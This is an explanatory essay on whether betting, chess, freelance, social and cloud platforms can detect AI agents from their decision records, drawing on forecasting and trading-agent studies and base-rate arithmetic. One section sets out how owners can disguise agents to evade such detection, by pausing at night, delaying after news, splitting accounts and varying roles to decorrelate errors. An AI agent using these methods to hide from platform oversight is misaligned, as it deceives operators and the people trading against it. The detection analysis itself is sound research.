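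Another comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from them.

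Bots also do well in tournaments by answering nearly every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a standard bot ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants in Metaculus's spring tournament, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered the most questions. It outranked over a thousand people who answered fewer questions, but was in the bottom half of those who answered about as many as it did.

Forecasting as well as the best people can be very profitable where ordinary people set the prices. A startup founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If Kalshi's prices had been fair, the chance of a gain that large would have been at most one in 57,000, whatever the AI bet on. So luck is an unlikely explanation, although people hear about such an account only because its results are extraordinary. The founder didn't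 expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

Most trading agents do much worse. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of agents set up by members of the public. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrency with real money for three weeks, and only 16% finished in profit. In the second, where most of the money was simulated, agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders. In *LiveOption* (2026), the typical return for agents trading options was negative in every task.

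*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) ran six models as stock traders 91 times over three periods, including a crash and a long decline. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. The agents' choices also did no better than random stocks from the same sector. But Wang tested small and mid-sized models on 56 of the largest American companies, whose prices are among the hardest to beat. A stronger system could fail to beat those prices and still profit from neglected contracts on a prediction market.

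An AI agent can beat any human at chess by running a free engine, but it may never have such a large advantage in forecasting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much depends on chance. If they are right, the best agents and the best people will have similar results in political betting, so an exceptional record won't distinguish an agent from a person there as it can in chess.

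### When the agent is better than the benchmark

Scoring a bet against a later price works only to the extent that the later price reflects what the bettor worked out. Suppose an agent correctly judges that a contract has a 50% chance of paying a dollar and buys it at 40 cents, for an expected return of 25%. If nobody else reaches the same conclusion and the price drifts down to 36 cents before the event, the operator will score this good decision at -10%.

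Let w be the share of the agent's edge that appears, on average, in the closing price. Then

average score = w × edge

and the number of bets needed to detect the edge is

n = ((z_a + z_b) × sd / (w × edge))²

where sd is the standard deviation of the scores. With the earlier figures for closing line value, a 2% edge and scores that vary by 5%, the formula gives:

| Share of the edge in the closing price (w) | Bets needed |
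|---|---|
| 100% | 39 |
| 50% | 155 |
| 25% | 620 |
| 10% | 3,900 |
| 5% | 15,500 |

Detecting the same edge from profits on even-money bets also takes about 15,500 bets. The closing price is therefore the faster test as long as it reflects more than a twentieth of what the agent knows. A fairly poor benchmark can still be useful, but an operator that relies on closing prices alone will miss agents whose information never reaches the price. This is most likely in small markets with few other well-informed traders. In busy markets, competition among AIs should make closing prices more accurate and leave each agent a smaller edge.

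A benchmark that scores accounts by their agreement with a program can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose an agent agrees with a weaker program on 90% of decisions and is right in 80% of the cases where they disagree. The agent scores 90%, while an account that always copied the program would score 100% despite making worse decisions. The operator can correct this by waiting for results and checking who was right when the two disagreed. The operator would need about 16 disagreements, or about 160 decisions, to recognize the agent's superiority 80% of the time. In political forecasting, those results could take months.

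Careless timing can make a benchmark show skill that doesn't exist. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after a good headline and bet against it after a bad one. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when it matched headlines to prices by date, but it lost 0.07% when it used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price. The difference came largely from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. An exchange that recorded news a few minutes late could mistake an agent that reads quickly for one that knew the news beforehand.

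### Tying enough decisions to one actor

AI agents can bet on hundreds of markets a week, according to Astral Codex Ten. A test based on profit would need 6,900 independent even-money bets to detect a 3% edge. An agent placing 300 such bets a week would reach that number in 23 weeks, unless its owner split them among several accounts.

Even a full tournament is short by this standard. Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions in spring 2026. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) points out that measuring a Polymarket account's skill requires settled results from many markets, which limits the measure's use while trading continues.

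An operator might try to save time by pooling accounts that run the same model. This helps much less than it seems to, because copies of a model often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two accounts have a correlation of ρ, then N accounts contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. By the formula, the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding any number of further copies would hardly raise that figure. The questions came from a quiz about common misconceptions, so copies may agree less in a real market.

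As with bettors who all back the same teams, matching choices can show that accounts are connected but add little evidence of skill.

### Breadth, hours and speed

An agent can research almost any subject. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the company's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Few people could do both, and even fewer could also estimate the odds of a baseball game.

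But a betting syndicate could hire specialists in all three, and an ordinary script can trade hundreds of contracts without understanding any of them. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) describes conventional bots on the Solana cryptocurrency network by how often they trade, how many trades they make and how many different tokens they use. An AI agent might stand out on all of these measures, but bots without a language model do too. An account active at every hour of the day could also belong to such a bot, or to several people working in shifts.

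Speed may be more informative if the operator considers what an account had to read. A simple program can react to a headline in less than a second. Astral Codex Ten reports that one AI forecasting system consulted 212 sources in five minutes to answer a question about the common cold. A person might need days for the same research. An account that repeatedly makes good bets within half an hour of the release of long documents, in several languages and on unrelated subjects, would be a strong suspect. But the operator can't see what the account has read, and the account may be copying someone who has read the documents.

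How strongly the combination of breadth and speed suggests an AI agent depends on who else the operator thinks might be running the account. Suppose half of AI agents show this combination, compared with one in 10,000 ordinary customers and one in ten professional teams. Observing it would multiply the odds that the account belongs to an AI agent rather than an ordinary customer by 5,000, but the odds that it belongs to an AI agent rather than a professional team by only 5.

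These signs also cannot rule out a person who uses AI advice. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

### Shared mistakes and recognizable habits

AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. An operator could therefore test for AI agents by running the leading models on its own markets and looking for accounts that share their errors.

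The comparison between 0.77 and the human figures is weaker than it appears. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Every forecaster therefore shares the surprise when something unlikely occurs. Suppose two people forecast events that each have a 20% chance, and their forecasts differ from 20% only by small, independent mistakes of about 10 percentage points. The correlation between their errors would be

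0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.94

where 0.16 is the variance of the results and 0.01 the variance of each person's mistakes. Two good forecasters who have never met could thus look like copies of one model. An operator would have to compare an account with skilled people who answered the same questions.

Jo (2026) makes this point more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showing that apparent similarity between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so increasing skill adds to the difficulty.

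Some mistakes that look typical of AI may also be typical of people. Spiro compared the models' errors with those of Metaculus users across five subject areas. The two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT's release, when the users could hardly have been copying it. Five subjects are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that models learned these biases from human writing.

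Copies of a single model should be easier to recognize than AI in general. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers people prefer, is part of the cause. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version.

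But copies of the same model don't always make the same choices. Barton and colleagues gave models the same trading situations three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90–95%. The changes didn't measurably affect the quality of the choices. An operator that compared a suspect account's choices with those of its own copy of Qwen could easily fail to find a match, even if the account was also running Qwen.

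The software around a model may have a more visible effect on trades than the model does. In the real-money group that Barton and colleagues studied, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. They all used the same model and the same trading software. In the other group, the software showed agents a list of nine assets, and 46.5% of their new positions were in those assets, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random from everything available. Agents bought assets that just made the list of top gainers 1.75 times as often as those that just missed it.

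The second group's agents also typically used five times leverage (trading with borrowed money), in both calm and volatile markets. A trading platform could recognize habits like these without tracking mouse movements. The habits would make a popular agent product much easier to identify than an agent built by one person. But human traders also buy what an app shows them and keep its default settings.

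Experiments on coding agents support the same conclusion. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten agents by the order in which they searched, read, edited and tested code. A classifier identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, against about 11% for guessing, and recognized some harnesses (the software surrounding the model) almost perfectly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents tasks designed to reveal habits, such as whether they checked their edits and how they recovered from a failure. Within each type of harness, they identified which of 24 models the agent was using with 91–99% accuracy. When the test also included models they had no examples of, they distinguished known from unknown models with only about 80% accuracy.

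Neither study tested whether the programmer was human, and both used much more detailed records than most platforms have. GitHub, for example, receives the finished change to a program, but usually not a list of the files the programmer read before writing it.

Strategic games could provide a more direct comparison with people. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that people and language models reliably choose differently in these games. One of the four tests Teo proposes is whether rewording a problem changes the answer. This test is more practical for a researcher than for a bookmaker, who can't easily offer the same customer the same match twice.

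### What it costs an agent to look ordinary

The square-root limit on undetected profit restricts a busy agent more than a person who bets once a week. But it applies to any profitable account, so it doesn't help the operator decide whether an account belongs to an AI.

The signs that might point to AI are much easier to hide. An owner can tell the agent to stop trading at night, wait a few hours after news, and use a separate account for each subject. Waiting costs money when prices move quickly, but limiting each account to one sport may cost nothing. Agents can follow such instructions well. In six paired tests, Wang added a rule telling an agent to hold 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain. The share it held in stocks fell every time, by 30 percentage points on average.

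An owner of many agents can also make their mistakes less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Mixing two models reduced it to 0.40. So an operator can expect correlated errors from careless owners, but not from one who knows about the test.

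Research costs may limit agents more than the need for disguise does. The forecast about colds cost $8, so an agent that paid this much for each bet and had a 5% edge would have to stake more than $160 per bet to make a profit. Other systems are much cheaper. In Barton and colleagues' comparison of models, a decision cost about 49 cents with Claude Fable 5 and 2 cents with one of the Qwen models, with no detectable difference in quality. If a bookmaker cut a customer's maximum bet to $5, a 5% edge would earn an average of 25 cents per bet before research costs, so an agent using the Qwen model could still make a little money, but one using Claude Fable 5 would lose money.

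### Which platforms could do it

The operator's reasons for looking also vary. A bookmaker can limit skilled customers without knowing which of them use AI, and an exchange that collects fees may welcome an agent that trades all day. The platforms differ just as much in the evidence they have:

| Platform | Benchmark | Decisions per account | Who else leaves a similar record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting and trading | Later prices, then results | Up to hundreds a week | Syndicates, ordinary bots, copiers |
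| Chess | A stronger engine, immediately | Dozens per game | People using an engine |
| Freelance marketplaces | Client ratings and occasional tests | A few jobs a week | Agencies, people using AI |
| Social networks | None for quality, only votes and replies | Up to hundreds of posts a week | Persuasive writers, publicity teams |
| Cloud accounts | None for most decisions | Thousands of commands a day | Ordinary scripts |

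Chess sites come closest to meeting the first three premises. They have a benchmark that no player can beat, an immediate score for every move and a strong reason to catch cheaters. They don't need the premise about telling AI from people, because their rules forbid engine help whether a person or an agent enters the moves. The benchmark is weaker in poker, which has hidden cards and mixed strategies.

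Betting and trading platforms can often find an account with an advantage, but would struggle to show that an AI runs it. They would have the best chance with a group of accounts using the same product, like the ones that rushed to buy a single token.

Clients on a freelance marketplace often lack the expertise to judge the work they buy, and five-star ratings are too common to distinguish an excellent freelancer from a good one. Volume is a better clue. An account that delivers legal translation, audio editing and database design on the same day probably isn't one unaided person, but it could be an agency. A marketplace could set its own test tasks, as the researchers did with coding agents, though it would first need results from human freelancers for comparison. It may have little reason to do so if clients are satisfied and it earns a commission on every job.

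Social networks have no benchmark for a good post, and unusual persuasiveness, as in the Reddit experiment, doesn't show that an account is run by an AI. A network would do better to look for accounts that repeat the same arguments or promote the same cause. Hidden automation damages trust, which gives the network a reason to look, but automated accounts can also make its audience seem larger.

Cloud companies rent out computers, and nearly all their customers automate their work. A program that starts a hundred machines at 3 a.m. is normal, and the company has no way to judge whether starting them was a good decision. It can see payments, network connections and, in some cases, which AI services an account contacts. This information could help it find an agent using stolen cards or attacking other computers, but wouldn't help it distinguish a capable agent that pays its bills from any other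 software.

### A thousand agents among ten million accounts

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and AI agents operate 1,000 of them. A test detects 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts:

- Agents flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Other accounts flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999
- Precision: 990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven flags are wrong. No published test of decision records comes close to this accuracy with skilled people in the comparison group. If the false positive rate were 1%, about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

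A test that looked for strong decisions over a wide range of subjects would also be more likely to wrongly flag skilled professionals than other customers. If one customer in a thousand is a skilled professional, the platform has about 10,000 of them, and the test could flag nearly all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of customers overall. A second test that caught 99% of agents and flagged 1% of people could raise precision to 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Professionals who looked like agents on the first test because they were fast and careful would probably look like agents on the second.

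Supporters of profiling can reply that a flag only has to select accounts for an identity check, not prove anything, and this test raises the share of agents from 0.01% of all accounts to 9% of those checked. If a check costs the platform $5, including business lost from annoyed customers, and finding an agent is worth $500, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one exceeds 1%. The reply is strongest for fleets whose owner uses invented or stolen identities, because one failed check may expose the other accounts.

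But an identity check only establishes who is responsible for an account, so an owner who lets an agent use their own verified account will pass. If only a fifth of the flagged agents fail the check, the platform will find 198 of them by checking 10,989 accounts, a success rate of 1.8%, which still justifies the cost. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would have to check about 101,000 accounts to find the same 198, a success rate of 0.2%, and the checks would cost far more than they were worth.
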